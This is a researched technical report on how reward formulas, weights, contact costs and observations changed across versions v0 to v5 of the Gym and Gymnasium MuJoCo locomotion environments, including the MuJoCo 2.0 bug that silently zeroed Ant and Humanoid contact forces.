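# How rewards changed across versions of the Gym and Gymnasium MuJoCo locomotion environments

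## The locomotion tasks, their reward terms and their version numbers

The MuJoCo locomotion environments are six simulated robots on which researchers test reinforcement learning algorithms. They come with Gym, a software package that OpenAI released in 2016, and with its successor Gymnasium, which the Farama Foundation maintains. The physics engine MuJoCo (Multi-Joint dynamics with Contact) computes how the robots move. Papers usually report the total reward that a trained program collects with each robot, and readers compare these numbers across papers and years. The numbers may not be comparable, because the reward changed between versions v0 and v5, in some cases while the environment's name stayed the same.

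### Reinforcement learning and the six robots

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning that deals with sequences of decisions. *OpenAI Gym* (Brockman, Cheung and colleagues, 2016) describes an agent (the learning program) acting in an environment (the task). At each step, the agent takes an action, then receives an observation and a reward, which is a single number. An episode begins in a randomly drawn initial state and ends when the environment reaches a terminal state. The return is the sum of the rewards in one episode, and the agent's goal is to maximize the expected return.

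An episode can also end because time runs out. *Gymnasium* (Towers, Kwiatkowski and colleagues, 2024) separates termination, which depends on the robot's state, from truncation, which depends only on elapsed time. In the locomotion tasks, termination usually means that the robot has fallen, and truncation comes after 1000 steps by default. A return therefore depends on both how well the robot moved and how long it stayed up.

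In all six tasks the action is a set of torques at the robot's joints, and the goal is to move forward as fast as possible. Swimmer is a chain of three links in a viscous fluid, with two motors. Hopper has a single leg and three motors. Walker2d has two legs and six motors, as does HalfCheetah, a two-dimensional running robot. Ant has four legs and eight motors. Humanoid has arms, legs, a torso and seventeen motors.

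These tasks became a standard benchmark because the field lacked one. *Benchmarking Deep Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control* (Duan, Chen and colleagues, 2016) pointed out that algorithms that choose among a few discrete actions could be compared on Atari games, while those that output continuous actions, such as joint torques, had no common test. The paper introduced rllab, a suite of 31 tasks with reference implementations of the algorithms, and Gym adapted some of its robot tasks from rllab. The Farama Foundation estimates that hundreds if not thousands of papers have since used the MuJoCo environments. It also acknowledges that the robot models date from around 2012 and do not resemble real machines, and that current algorithms can solve even the hardest tasks. Much of the tasks' remaining value is in the accumulated record of scores, and changing the reward makes new scores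 hard to compare with old ones.

### The reward formula

The general formula for the reward at one step is

reward = healthy reward + forward reward − control cost − contact cost

The healthy reward is a fixed bonus for each step on which the robot has not fallen. The forward reward is a weight times the robot's forward speed, which the environment computes as the distance covered during the step divided by the step's duration. The control cost is a weight times the sum of the squared actions. The contact cost is a weight times the sum of the squared external forces and torques on the robot's body parts. These come from MuJoCo's cfrc_ext array, which holds six numbers per body part (three for force and three for torque).

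Only Ant and Humanoid have all four terms. The weights below are the v5 defaults from the Farama Foundation's documentation pages *Ant*, *Humanoid*, *Hopper*, *Walker2D*, *Half Cheetah* and *Swimmer*.

| Robot | Healthy reward | Forward weight | Control weight | Contact weight | Step duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 5 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.05 s |
| Humanoid | 5 | 1.25 | 0.1 | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.015 s |
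| Hopper | 1 | 1 | 10⁻³ | none | 0.008 s |
| Walker2d | 1 | 1 | 10⁻³ | none | 0.008 s |
| HalfCheetah | none | 1 | 0.1 | none | 0.05 s |
| Swimmer | none | 1 | 10⁻⁴ | none | 0.04 s |

The definition of "healthy" depends on the robot. Ant is healthy while its torso is between 0.2 and 1.0 metres high and all its state values are finite. Humanoid's torso must be between 1.0 and 2.0 metres high. Hopper must keep its torso above 0.7 metres and within 0.2 radians of upright, while Walker2d must keep its torso between 0.8 and 2.0 metres and within one radian of upright. HalfCheetah and Swimmer have no such condition and never terminate, so their episodes always last the full 1000 steps.

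The Ant and Humanoid contact costs limit the effect of large forces differently. Ant clips every entry of cfrc_ext to the range from −1 to 1 before squaring it, so a foot that strikes the ground with a force of 50 adds the same penalty as one that strikes with a force of 1. Humanoid has a ceiling of 10, but the Farama Foundation's documentation is inconsistent about where it applies. The printed formula applies it to the squared forces before multiplying by the weight, which would limit the penalty to a negligible 0.000005 per step. The list of arguments describes it as a limit on the contact cost itself, which would allow a penalty large enough to matter.

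A hypothetical Ant step illustrates the relative size of the reward terms. The robot moves at 3 m/s, covering 0.15 metres in the 0.05-second step, and its eight actions are 0.8, −0.6, 0.5, −0.5, 0.4, −0.2, 0.3 and −0.1. Two feet press on the ground, and all twelve of their force and torque entries exceed the clipping range. The rest of the array is zero.

- Healthy reward: 1
- Forward reward: 1 × 0.15 / 0.05 = 3
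- Control cost: 0.5 × (0.64 + 0.36 + 0.25 + 0.25 + 0.16 + 0.04 + 0.09 + 0.01) = 0.5 × 1.8 = 0.9
- Contact cost: 0.0005 × 12 = 0.006

The reward is 1 + 3 − 0.9 − 0.006 = 3.094, and a thousand such steps would give a return of 3094. If the engine reported no contact forces, the reward for the same step would be 3.1.

The healthy reward also lets some robots earn a return without moving. An Ant that stands still for a whole episode collects about 1000 and a Humanoid about 5000, whereas a motionless HalfCheetah gets nothing. A return of 3000 thus means brisk running for HalfCheetah, but for Humanoid it is less than the return for standing still. *Measuring Progress in Deep Reinforcement Learning Sample Efficiency* (2021) notes that scores on these tasks lie on different scales and that papers rarely normalise them. The DeepMind Control Suite of 2018, a rival set of MuJoCo tasks, was created partly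 to make scores comparable between tasks, and its returns always fall between 0 and 1000.

### Where the terms came from

The four terms predate Gym. The Ant documentation traces that environment to Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, who trained a simulated biped and a simulated quadruped to run. Their reward for the quadruped was

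forward velocity − 10⁻⁶ × ‖u‖² − 10⁻³ × ‖f‖² + 0.05

where u is the vector of joint torques, f stands for the impact forces, and ‖·‖² is the sum of squares. The biped had the same four terms with different weights. Duan and colleagues kept this structure in rllab, and Gymnasium has it still, but the numbers have moved a good deal.

| Robot | Healthy reward | Control weight | Contact weight |
|---|---|---|---|
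| Quadruped, 2015 | 0.05 | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻³ |
| Ant, rllab | 0.05 | 5 × 10⁻³ | 5 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Ant-v5 | 1 | 0.5 | 5 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Biped, 2015 | 0.2 | 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻⁵ |
| Simple Humanoid, rllab | 0.2 | 5 × 10⁻⁴ | 5 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Humanoid-v5 | 5 | 0.1 | 5 × 10⁻⁷ |

Ant-v5 has the same contact weight as the rllab Ant and the same clipping to the range from −1 to 1, but its healthy reward is twenty times larger. The control weights can be compared directly only where the actions span the same range. The rllab humanoid also penalized sideways and vertical velocity, which the current formula does not, and its contact penalty as printed uses the norm of the forces instead of the squared norm. So rllab scores for "Ant" and "Humanoid" were never on the same scale as scores from any Gym version.

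Schulman and colleagues explain why the robot receives a constant bonus for staying upright. The squared terms are penalties, so without the bonus, a robot that thrashes about early in training without getting anywhere receives a negative reward at every step. Its best available policy may then be to fall over at once and end the episode. A constant bonus makes longer episodes worthwhile, provided it is large enough. An Ant-v5 agent that draws its eight actions uniformly between −1 and 1 incurs an average control cost of 0.5 × 8/3, or about 1.33 per step, which exceeds the healthy reward of 1. The healthy reward outweighs the control cost only once the agent has learned to move its joints less.

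The bonus also makes standing still a viable strategy. Duan and colleagues list staying at the origin and diving slowly forward among the local optima of their locomotion tasks. *Trust Region Policy Optimization* (2015), an earlier paper with Schulman as first author, used a bonus of 1 for Hopper and reported that an agent could earn it by balancing with no forward velocity.

*Trust Region Policy Optimization* added a penalty to the walker's reward for strong impacts of the feet against the ground, to encourage a smooth walk instead of a hopping gait. The rllab walker had neither this penalty nor a healthy reward, and Gymnasium's Walker2d has only the healthy reward. The case for an impact penalty is stronger when the policy is meant for a real robot. *Model-free Reinforcement Learning for Robust Locomotion using Demonstrations from Trajectory Optimization* (2021) found that without one the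 feet hit the surface hard on every landing, which can damage the robot. A policy that relies on hard impacts also exploits weaknesses in the simulator's contact model, so it performs poorly outside the simulation. Both the healthy reward and the impact penalty remain in use. The reward in *Learning Humanoid Locomotion over Challenging Terrain* (2024) includes an alive reward and a penalty on excessive contact force at the feet.

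### Three things that carry version numbers

A researcher who runs one of these tasks depends on three pieces of software, each with its own numbering.

A program loads a task by its environment ID, which consists of a name and a version, such as Ant-v4. The ID determines which environment code runs, including the reward formula and its default weights.

A single release of the package, Gym or Gymnasium, can offer several environment versions. According to the Farama Foundation's history, v0 of the MuJoCo environments appeared in gym 0.0.1 in 2016, and v1 followed shortly afterwards in gym 0.1.0. Version v2 arrived in gym 0.9.5 and v3 in gym 0.12.0, both in 2018, and v5 arrived in gymnasium 1.0.0. The Farama Foundation's *MuJoCo* documentation lists v2 to v5 and recommends v5. Versions v2 to v4 remain available for reproducibility, while v0 and v1 have been removed.

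The third piece is the MuJoCo engine and its bindings, the Python package that the environment uses to call the engine. Versions v2 and v3 of the environments use the mujoco-py bindings. DeepMind acquired MuJoCo in October 2021, made it open source in 2022 and released its own bindings, called "mujoco", which v4 and v5 use. In the Gymnasium documentation, "MuJoCo v3" means version 3 of the environments, not release 3 of the engine.

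An environment ID does not determine which release of the physics engine is used. The documentation gives only a minimum for each version: mujoco-py 1.50 for v2, mujoco 2.1.3 for v4 and mujoco 2.3.3 for v5. Two laboratories can therefore both report results on Ant-v4, with identical environment code, while using different compatible releases of the engine. This usually matters little, though the Farama Foundation warns that the simulator's exact behaviour shifts slightly between mujoco releases because the order of floating-point operations changes. But the contact cost depends on an array that the engine fills in, so a change in what the engine writes there changes the reward without any edit to the environment. The documentation for Ant and Humanoid warns that users of v3 and earlier have reported contact forces of zero with mujoco-py releases above 2.0.

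### What a new version number promises

When they introduced Gym, Brockman and colleagues guaranteed that any change to an environment would increase its version number, because results from before and after the change would not be comparable. For example, the pole-balancing task CartPole would go from v0 to v1 if its functionality changed.

Gymnasium inherited the policy in a somewhat softer form. Towers and colleagues describe a convention that changes to an environment's behaviour "should" raise its version number. According to the README of the Farama Foundation's *gymnasium 1.3.0*, versioning is strict, and the number increases by one when a change "might impact learning results". The maintainers must therefore judge in advance whether an edit could affect training.

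This kind of promise covers only changes that someone makes to the environment, not the effects of a user installing a newer engine. The maintainers also haven't always kept it. The robot model of Humanoid changed slightly in gym 0.21 while the IDs Humanoid-v2 and Humanoid-v3 stayed the same, and the documentation now cautions that training results from before and after that release are not comparable. Below, a "silent change" means a change in the reward an agent receives that the environment ID does not reveal.

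## What the code and changelogs record from v0 to v5

The default reward weights appear to be the same in every version. The changelogs record no edits to them between v0 and v5, and the weights match in the surviving copies of the source code. The versions differ in whether the reward included the contact cost and whether a robot that had just fallen still received its healthy reward.

| Version | First release | Date | Bindings | Main change for the return |
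|---|---|---|---|---|
| v0 | gym 0.0.1 | 2016 | mujoco-py | first version |
| v1 | gym 0.1.0 | shortly after v0 | mujoco-py | step limit raised to 1000 |
| v2 | gym 0.9.5 | 2018 | mujoco-py 1.50 or later | newer physics engine |
| v3 | gym 0.12.0 | 2018 | mujoco-py 1.50 or later | users can set the weights |
| v4 | gym 0.24.0 | 2022 | mujoco 2.1.3 or later | Ant and Humanoid lose the contact cost |
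| v5 | gymnasium 1.0.0 | 8 October 2024 | mujoco 2.3.3 or later | contact cost restored, healthy reward corrected |

The releases and years up to v3 come from the Farama Foundation's history of the environments, and the date of gymnasium 1.0.0 comes from the foundation's *Gymnasium Release Notes*. The minimum mujoco version for v4 is 2.1.3 in the documentation pages but 2.2.0 in the history.

### Weights by robot and version

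| Robot | Versions | Healthy | Forward | Control | Contact | Best evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | v0–v3 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 5 × 10⁻⁴ | documentation |
| Ant | v4 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | off by default | documentation, code of a port |
| Ant | v5 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 5 × 10⁻⁴ | documentation |
| Humanoid | v0–v3 | 5 | 1.25 | 0.1 | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | documentation |
| Humanoid | v4 | 5 | 1.25 | 0.1 | missing | documentation |
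| Humanoid | v5 | 5 | 1.25 | 0.1 | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | documentation |
| Hopper | v0–v5 | 1 | 1 | 10⁻³ | none | v3 code and a logged step |
| Walker2d | v0–v5 | 1 | 1 | 10⁻³ | none | code from v2 or earlier |
| HalfCheetah | v0–v5 | none | 1 | 0.1 | none | v5 code |
| Swimmer | v0–v5 | none | 1 | 10⁻⁴ | none | v5 documentation |

The evidence is weakest for v0 and v1. Their entries are the reward weights from later versions, on the assumption that any change would appear in the changelog.

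The blog post *2020 01 12 Mujoco* reproduces Gym's Walker2d code as found in January 2020. The reward is the distance covered divided by the step's duration, plus an alive bonus of 1.0, minus 10⁻³ times the sum of the squared actions. These values are constants in the step function and the constructor takes no arguments, so the code is from v2 or earlier. The v5 defaults are the same values.

The same post contains a small test of Hopper-v3. Its author sent the robot the action (0, 0, −1) and printed the result: a forward velocity of −0.009875 m/s and a reward of 0.989125. With the default weights, the formula gives

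1 + 1 × (−0.009875) − 0.001 × (0² + 0² + 1²) = 0.989125

and the two values agree to every digit that the program printed. A single step cannot determine three weights separately, but an accidental match to fifteen decimal places is hardly credible.

A blog post by Angry_Panda (2025), *元强化学习算法* ("Meta-reinforcement-learning algorithms"), reproduces the full code of HalfCheetah-v5. The constructor sets the forward weight to 1.0 and the control weight to 0.1, and the reward is the weighted forward term minus the weighted control term. The changelog in the same file lists no change to the reward at v5, only a renamed diagnostic value.

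MushroomRL, a reinforcement learning library, includes its own version of Gymnasium's Ant. *Source code for mushroom_rl.environments.mujoco_envs.ant* has the four weights from the table and sets `use_contact_forces` to False by default, as in Ant-v4. To calculate the contact cost, the code clips each force to the range from −1 to 1, squares the results, adds them up and then applies the weight, in the same order as the Gymnasium documentation for Ant.

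### v0 to v2: weights written into the code

The Farama Foundation attributes v1 to "several configuration errors" in v0, and the changelogs list two changes. The first raised the maximum number of steps in an episode to 1000 for the robot tasks. The reward per step did not change, but a robot that stayed upright could now collect it for longer. The changelogs do not give the earlier limit, so they are not enough to convert a v0 return into a v1 return.

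The second change in v1 gave environments a reward threshold, the return at which a task counts as solved. The threshold does not affect the reward. EnvPool's *Mujoco (gym)*, which documents a separate implementation of these tasks, still lists thresholds of 6000 for Ant, 4800 for HalfCheetah and 360 for Swimmer.

Version v2 moved the environments to mujoco-py 1.50 or later. The changelogs list no other change, and the Farama Foundation describes major improvements to the backend. The reward formula stayed the same, but the new ID was appropriate because a different engine can produce slightly different motion from the same actions.

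That requirement was only a minimum, so a user could load Ant-v2 with MuJoCo 2.0. In *Contact forces are zero in Ant-v2/v3*, the GitHub user pratikac and others reported that the contact forces in Ant and Humanoid were zero under MuJoCo 2.0. The contact cost in the reward was then also zero.

### v3: the ID no longer fixes the weights

Up to v2, the environments accepted no arguments. Hopper-v2 always used a healthy reward of 1 and a control weight of 10⁻³, so a reader could infer the whole reward formula from the environment ID.

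In v3 the Gym developers turned the constants into arguments. A user can load Hopper-v3 with a different control weight, healthy reward, forward weight or robot body file. The defaults match the old constants. But the ID alone no longer fully specifies the environment, so a paper that reports a score on "Hopper-v3" also has to state any non-default arguments.

Anyone who copied the example code from the Farama Foundation's v4-era Hopper page would have changed the reward. The example of the new arguments sets the control weight to 0.1, while the table just below it gives the default as 0.001. The control cost would therefore be 100 times the default. A Hopper driving all three motors at full torque would lose 0.3 per step instead of 0.003, against a healthy reward of 1, and the environment ID would stay the same. The corresponding line on the Hopper-v5 page uses 10⁻³.

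Version v5 added another argument of this kind, frame_skip, which sets how many simulation steps the engine runs for each action. The forward reward is a speed, so a robot that runs at 3 m/s earns 3 per step whether the step lasts 0.05 or 0.1 seconds. If the robot keeps its speed, doubling the step's duration doubles the distance covered in 1000 steps but does not change the forward part of the return. The agent also chooses actions half as often, which may make the task easier or harder.

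### v4: new bindings and two lost contact costs

In 2022 the Gym maintainers ported the environments to DeepMind's bindings as v4. In the release notes for Gym 0.24.0, they wrote that v4 should have the same training curves as v3. They qualified this for Ant, which had a contact parameter that they said v3 "did not apply". Users could enable it in v4, but the maintainers had found that it made performance significantly worse.

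This account fits Ant-v3 only where the engine returned zeros for contact forces. With an older engine, Ant-v3 subtracted a contact cost. It was therefore reasonable for researchers who had run v3 on MuJoCo 2.0 to expect equal curves, but less so for those who had used MuJoCo 1.5.

**Ant-v4** has a single switch, use_contact_forces, which controls two separate things. When it is True, the environment adds the contact forces to the observation and subtracts the contact cost from the reward. When it is False, it does neither, and the reward is

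healthy reward + forward reward − control cost

Ant-v4 sets `use_contact_forces` to False by default, so its reward formula is in effect the same as that of an Ant-v3 whose contact forces read zero. It gives a higher reward than an Ant-v3 with working contact forces for the same motion whenever the robot touches anything.

The maintainers had chosen the default because of a training experiment, and the OpenAI Gym documentation gave the reason in a note that training with contact forces "can perform worse". In December 2022 Andreas Kallinteris objected that the two arms of that experiment had used different reward functions. An agent whose reward subtracts a contact cost will have a lower return than one whose reward does not, even if both move identically. He also pointed out that the documentation did not mention the difference in reward. His bug report survives, with the replies, in Lightrun's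 copy, *MuJoCo.Ant contact forces being off by default*.

One of the maintainers, rodrigodelazcano, conceded that the team had overlooked the effect of the contact cost on the return and that the original justification was wrong, but he did not conclude that the environment needed a new version. In his view, Ant-v4 had the same reward as v2 and v3 once a user switched on the contact forces, and v2 and v3 were still available for reproducing old results. A second maintainer proposed a note in the documentation, which "should avoid the need for a v5 environment".

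Their position has some merit, because the ID had changed from v3 to v4, as the versioning rule required, and anyone who read the environment's arguments could recover the old formula. But most people load an environment with its defaults, and the release notes had led them to expect the same behavior as v3. Kallinteris was later credited in the v5 code.

**Humanoid-v4** has no such switch. The Farama Foundation gives two accounts of the environment's contact cost on the same page. In a note under the reward formula, it says a bug in v4 made the cost "always 0". In the version history further down, it says v4 removed the contact cost and the arguments for its weight and range, and v5 restored them. The foundation's announcement of v5 repeats the "always 0" wording.

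The score is the same whether the cost term was removed or is present but always zero. The difference matters to someone who wants to restore the cost, because they could repair an existing term by fixing its input but would have to rewrite a missing one. The evidence favours removal. The version history is the more specific account, since it names the arguments that disappeared, including the weight that a working cost term would have needed.

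The contact forces themselves also seem to have been correct in v4. According to rodrigodelazcano, the maintainers had fixed them during the move to v4, and EnvPool, whose implementation follows Gymnasium's, lists 84 contact-force entries among the observations of Humanoid-v4. So the contact cost was "always 0" because it had been "removed" from the reward formula, not because the forces were missing.

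**HumanoidStandup** makes an instructive comparison. In this task the same robot starts on the ground and has to get up. The reward per step is

height reward + 1 − control cost − impact cost

where the height reward grows with the height of the torso, and the impact cost is the contact cost under another name. It has the weight 5 × 10⁻⁷ and the ceiling of 10 that Humanoid has. According to the Farama Foundation's *Humanoid Standup*, v5 made these numbers adjustable, with defaults "effectively the same as in v4". HumanoidStandup therefore kept its impact cost in v4, while Humanoid lost its own.

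The environment went straight from v2 to v4. The documentation warns that contact forces in v2 may also read zero with newer engines. An engine upgrade could therefore remove the impact cost from v2, and moving to v4 could restore it, whereas Humanoid's impact cost disappeared for all users in v4.

### v5: the contact cost returns

The v5 announcement appeared on 4 October 2024, four days before Gymnasium 1.0.0. In v5, Ant and Humanoid again have a contact cost, which is on by default.

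For Ant-v5, the developers split the old switch into two arguments. One sets whether the agent observes the contact forces, and the other sets the weight of the contact cost in the reward. Being able to change each separately would have avoided the confounded comparison behind the v4 default. Setting the weight to zero and leaving the forces out of the observation removes most of the differences between Ant-v5 and an unmodified Ant-v4. Humanoid-v5 restores the contact cost weight and ceiling from v3, and setting the weight to zero gives the v4 formula.

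The Farama Foundation's changelog for Ant also lists fixes to the diagnostic values that the environment returns with the reward. Before v5, the control cost entry sometimes held the contact cost, and the reported positions of Ant and Humanoid came from an array that lags one simulation step behind the robot's state. Neither fault changed the reward, but both matter for re-scoring, which means recomputing the return of recorded behaviour under another version's formula. A researcher who adds up values saved from an older Ant may get the wrong total.

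Since gymnasium 1.2.0, released on 27 June 2025, the main package has contained only v4 and v5 of these environments. The developers moved v2 and v3 to a companion package, Gymnasium-Robotics, because nobody maintained mujoco-py any longer and it hindered support for Python 3.13. Anyone repeating an old Ant-v3 experiment must now install that package and still choose an engine release on which the contact forces work.

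### The healthy reward on the step of the fall

The v5 changelogs for Ant and Humanoid list a second correction to the reward. Earlier versions gave the healthy reward "on every step", even when the robot was unhealthy, and v5 gives it only when the robot is healthy. The code shows that under default settings, a fallen robot in the earlier versions could not keep collecting this reward for the rest of the episode, although a literal reading of the changelogs suggests it could.

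In the Hopper-v3 code in *2020 01 12 Mujoco*, the environment adds the healthy reward if either of two conditions holds:

- the robot is healthy, or
- the argument terminate_when_unhealthy is True.

That argument is True by default, so the second condition always holds and the robot receives the bonus on every step, as the changelogs record. But the same argument also ends the episode on the first step that leaves the robot unhealthy, so the robot can receive at most one bonus while unhealthy, on the last step of the episode.

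If a user sets the argument to False, the episode continues after a fall. The second condition is then false, so the robot gets the bonus only while it is healthy, as it should. If the argument is True, the robot gets the bonus on every step, but at most one bonus per episode is unearned, because the episode ends on the step when the robot falls.

A Hopper that falls on its 50th step therefore collects 50 healthy rewards in v3 and 49 in v5. The total healthy reward for an episode that ends in a fall is lower in v5 by 1 for Hopper, Walker2d and Ant, and by 5 for Humanoid. The totals are the same if the robot is still upright at the 1000-step limit. A program could have collected the bonus repeatedly after a fall only if it ignored the end-of-episode signal and kept sending actions.

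The behaviour is older than v3. The earlier Walker2d code adds its alive bonus of 1.0 unconditionally and ends the episode when the torso is too low, too high or too far from upright, so it gives the same single unearned bonus. MushroomRL's *Source code for mushroom_rl.environments.mujoco_envs.hopper* offers a parallel for v4, as it uses the new bindings and has the same two-part condition as Hopper-v3. The Farama Foundation lists the correction only under v5, so v4 had inherited the condition.

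This correction is so small that it barely changes a trained agent's score. It may matter more to an agent that is still learning, because its episodes are short and it learns the most from the step in which it falls. The Farama Foundation reports that the change made learning faster.

### Where Humanoid's ceiling applies

The Humanoid documentation contradicts itself about when the ceiling of 10 applies. The printed formula applies it before multiplying by the weight of 5 × 10⁻⁷, while the list of arguments implies that it applies afterward. The HumanoidStandup page contains the same contradiction.

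The order greatly affects the size of the penalty. If one entry of cfrc_ext is 1000 and the rest are zero, the sum of squares is one million.

- Ceiling first: the sum drops to 10, and the cost is 10 × 5 × 10⁻⁷ = 0.000005.
- Weight first: the cost is 1,000,000 × 5 × 10⁻⁷ = 0.5, which is below the ceiling and stays as it is.

The second order is almost certainly the real one. If the ceiling came first, a single force entry of 3.2 would reach it, and nearly any contact with the ground would incur the same tiny penalty. The total penalty over 1000 steps could never exceed 0.005, while the robot would receive a reward of about 5000 for standing still. There would then be no reason to include the term or restore it.

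The ceiling is sensible if the weight is applied first, because it then takes effect only when the sum of squares passes 20 million, which corresponds to a single entry of about 4500. Ordinary steps stay below that, so the ceiling affects only violent collisions or numerical spikes in the simulation. The most that Humanoid can lose to contact in one step is then 10, or twice its healthy reward. Applying the ceiling first would limit the penalty to 0.000005 per step, which would be too small to prompt much discussion, yet the Farama Foundation's announcement links to discussions of how the restored cost affects performance.

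Ant avoids the ambiguity, because its limit applies to single forces and it has no ceiling on the total.

### Other software under the same names

Several libraries offer their own versions of these tasks, and an environment's name may then refer to a reward that no Gym release contained.

MushroomRL's Ant has the default weights of Ant-v4, but its contact cost uses only the force between the torso and the floor, in six numbers, while Gym's uses the forces on every part of the body. With contact forces switched on, Gym therefore penalizes an ordinary footfall and MushroomRL does not. MushroomRL also gives the healthy reward only when the robot is healthy *and* termination is on, whereas Hopper's code uses *or*. With default settings, this removes the unearned bonus on the last step, as v5 does, but turning termination off removes the healthy reward entirely.

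EnvPool keeps the v2 and v3 IDs as aliases for backward compatibility but runs all its environments on MuJoCo 3.6.0. An "Ant-v3" score from EnvPool therefore comes from a MuJoCo release that did not exist when Gym introduced Ant-v3. EnvPool's documentation lists 27 values in the Ant-v5 observation, while Gymnasium's Ant-v5 has 105 by default.

Meta-learning research, which trains agents to adapt quickly to new tasks, uses its own versions of HalfCheetah. Angry_Panda's post builds two of these on the HalfCheetah-v5 class, both with a control weight of 0.05 instead of 0.1. In one, the forward reward is the negative of the gap between the robot's speed and a target speed, so the best possible return is about zero. A results table labeled only "HalfCheetah" could refer to this reward or to Gym's.

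### Changes outside the formula

A return can also change because the robot's body or the agent's observations change, while the formula stays the same.

The clearest case is the Humanoid model, which the developers changed in gym 0.21 without giving Humanoid-v2 or Humanoid-v3 a new ID. Humanoid-v4 first appeared in gym 0.24, so all of its results date from after the change. Because of the engine problem, a "Humanoid-v3" score can come from any of four set-ups: the old or the new model, each with working contact forces or with zeros. All four share the same ID, so a reader needs to know both the Gym and engine releases to tell them apart.

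Until v5, Walker2d's feet had different friction coefficients, which determine how hard a foot can push along the ground before it slips. The right foot had 0.9 and the left had 1.9; v5 gives both 1.9. The model file in *2020 01 12 Mujoco* contains both numbers, and a comment explains that the left leg is a copy of the right one with the names changed. The thighs and torso also have a coefficient of 0.9, and in the related Hopper model the foot has 2.0 and the rest of the body 0.9. It looks as if someone raised the friction of one foot and forgot the other. Gaits learned on the old model may have favoured the foot with the better grip.

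The observations changed size. Up to v3, Ant's observation had 111 numbers: 13 positions, 14 velocities and 84 contact forces, six for each of 14 bodies. Ant-v4 dropped the forces by default, leaving 27 numbers. Ant-v5 has 105 because it restored all the forces except the six for the "worldbody", the fixed background of the simulation, where the force is always zero.

Humanoid's observation had 376 numbers through v4. Version v5 removed 28 that were always zero, so the agent lost no information. Of these, 22 described the worldbody (ten for inertia, six for velocity and six for contact force), and six were actuator forces on the robot's free-floating root, which has no motor. The Farama Foundation measured 5 to 7 per cent faster training without them, using one common implementation of the PPO algorithm.

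The change is more substantial for Ant. An agent in Ant-v5, unlike one in Ant-v4, can sense contact directly and is penalized for it, so a difference in return between the two versions may come from either change. The number of inputs also differs. A neural network trained on the 111 inputs of Ant-v3 cannot run on the 27 of Ant-v4 or the 105 of Ant-v5, so a researcher would have to adapt the observations before scoring an Ant-v3 agent in Ant-v5.

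The table below marks each change as silent or as announced by a new environment ID.

| Change | Before | After | Came with | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step limit, robot tasks | lower | 1000 | v1 | announced |
| Contact forces, Ant and Humanoid v2 and v3 | real values | zero | MuJoCo 2.0 | silent |
| Humanoid model, v2 and v3 | original | slightly altered | gym 0.21 | silent |
| Ant observation | 111 | 27 | v4 | announced |
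| Ant observation | 27 | 105 | v5 | announced |
| Humanoid observation | 376 | 348 | v5 | announced |
| Walker2d foot friction, right and left | 0.9 and 1.9 | 1.9 and 1.9 | v5 | announced |

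## Direct tests that found the contact forces reading zero

The contact cost in Ant and Humanoid v2 and v3 became zero because of a change in MuJoCo 2.0, released on 1 October 2018. The environments compute the cost from the array cfrc_ext, which the engine no longer filled by default from that release on. Users discovered this when they looked at the observations of a robot that was plainly touching the ground and found zeros where the contact forces should have been.

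### How the array came to be empty

MuJoCo runs the stages of each simulation step in a fixed order, which is listed in the *Computation* chapter of its manual. MuJoCo first works out which bodies are touching. A solver then computes the contact forces and the acceleration of every joint, and MuJoCo uses the accelerations to move the robot.

At that point the contact forces exist only in the solver's coordinates. A separate function, mj_rnePostConstraint, converts them into a force and a torque on each body part and writes the results into cfrc_ext. The letters "rne" stand for recursive Newton-Euler, a standard method for computing forces in a chain of linked bodies. The robot's motion does not depend on this conversion, so a program that needs only the motion can skip it.

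MuJoCo 1.5 ran the function by default. Version 2.0 runs it only if the robot's model contains force-related sensors that need the results, according to the change list on *mujoco.org*, then the engine's website. For other models, users "can still call it directly" to fill cfrc_ext and two related arrays. The developers gave no reason for the change, but it fits with the rest of the release, which made simulating large models up to 40 per cent faster.

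Gym's Ant and Humanoid models had no such sensors, and the v2 and v3 code did not call the function. With MuJoCo 2.0, one step of Ant-v2 therefore goes as follows:

1. The environment passes eight torques to the engine, which runs five simulation steps.
2. In each of these, the engine computes the contact forces and moves the robot. The feet push against the ground as they should.
3. The engine skips mj_rnePostConstraint, so cfrc_ext keeps the zeros it started with.
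4. The environment reads cfrc_ext, clips the entries, squares them and adds them up. The contact cost is 0.0005 × 0 = 0.
5. The environment copies the same zeros into the observation that it gives the agent.

This sequence causes no error because the array still exists and has the right size, and zero is the expected contact force for a robot in mid-air. Hopper, Walker2d, HalfCheetah and Swimmer are unaffected because their rewards and observations don't use the array.

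MuJoCo's developers never treated this as a bug. The current manual has the same rule about sensors and a general warning that "nothing happens automatically" in the engine's pipeline. In principle, a user of Ant-v3 could have restored the contact cost without changing any code, by loading a robot file with a suitable force sensor.

### The reports of 2019

MuJoCo 2.0 came out between v2 and v3 of the environments. Gym's changelog dates v2 to 24 January 2018 and v3 to 26 February 2019, although the Farama Foundation's history puts v3 in 2018. If the changelog is right, MuJoCo 2.0 was almost five months old when v3 came out. The v3 environments still relied on the old engine's behaviour.

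In June 2019 the GitHub user pratikac reported that the last 84 of the 111 entries in Ant's observation, which hold the contact forces, were always zero. The user reasoned that some of these forces should be nonzero because the ant was standing on the ground.

A reply extended the finding to Humanoid and pointed out the consequence for the reward, which now differed between MuJoCo 2.0 and earlier releases. Its author asked whether that was intentional. A Gym maintainer treated it as a bug and suspected that an earlier change to Gym, pull request 1401, had let it in. (A pull request is a proposed change to a project's code.)

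In a second report, *[Question] Observation in Humanoid/Ant-v2*, a user noticed that zeros dominated the observations of both robots and asked whether anyone else saw the same. The fault is harder to recognize in Humanoid, where contact forces fill only 84 of the 376 observation entries by EnvPool's list, compared with three quarters of Ant's. Humanoid already had 28 harmless permanent zeros, which v5 later removed. With MuJoCo 2.0 the total rose to 106, and a user could easily assume the new zeros were harmless too.

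A maintainer closed this second report in favour of an older one. The user anyboby objected that contact forces are part of the reward and should not change between supported combinations of mujoco-py and the MuJoCo engine. The same user had also posted a workaround and reported that it produced the same rewards as MuJoCo 1.5 when the states were equal.

That comparison is valuable because it concerns the reward itself, while the other users looked only at observations and inferred the missing cost from the code. Their inference is sound, since the environment computes the cost from the same array, but anyboby's check also suggests that the rest of the reward stayed the same between the two engines. It was one user's informal test, though, and anyboby warned that only the exact versions used in a paper could give certainty.

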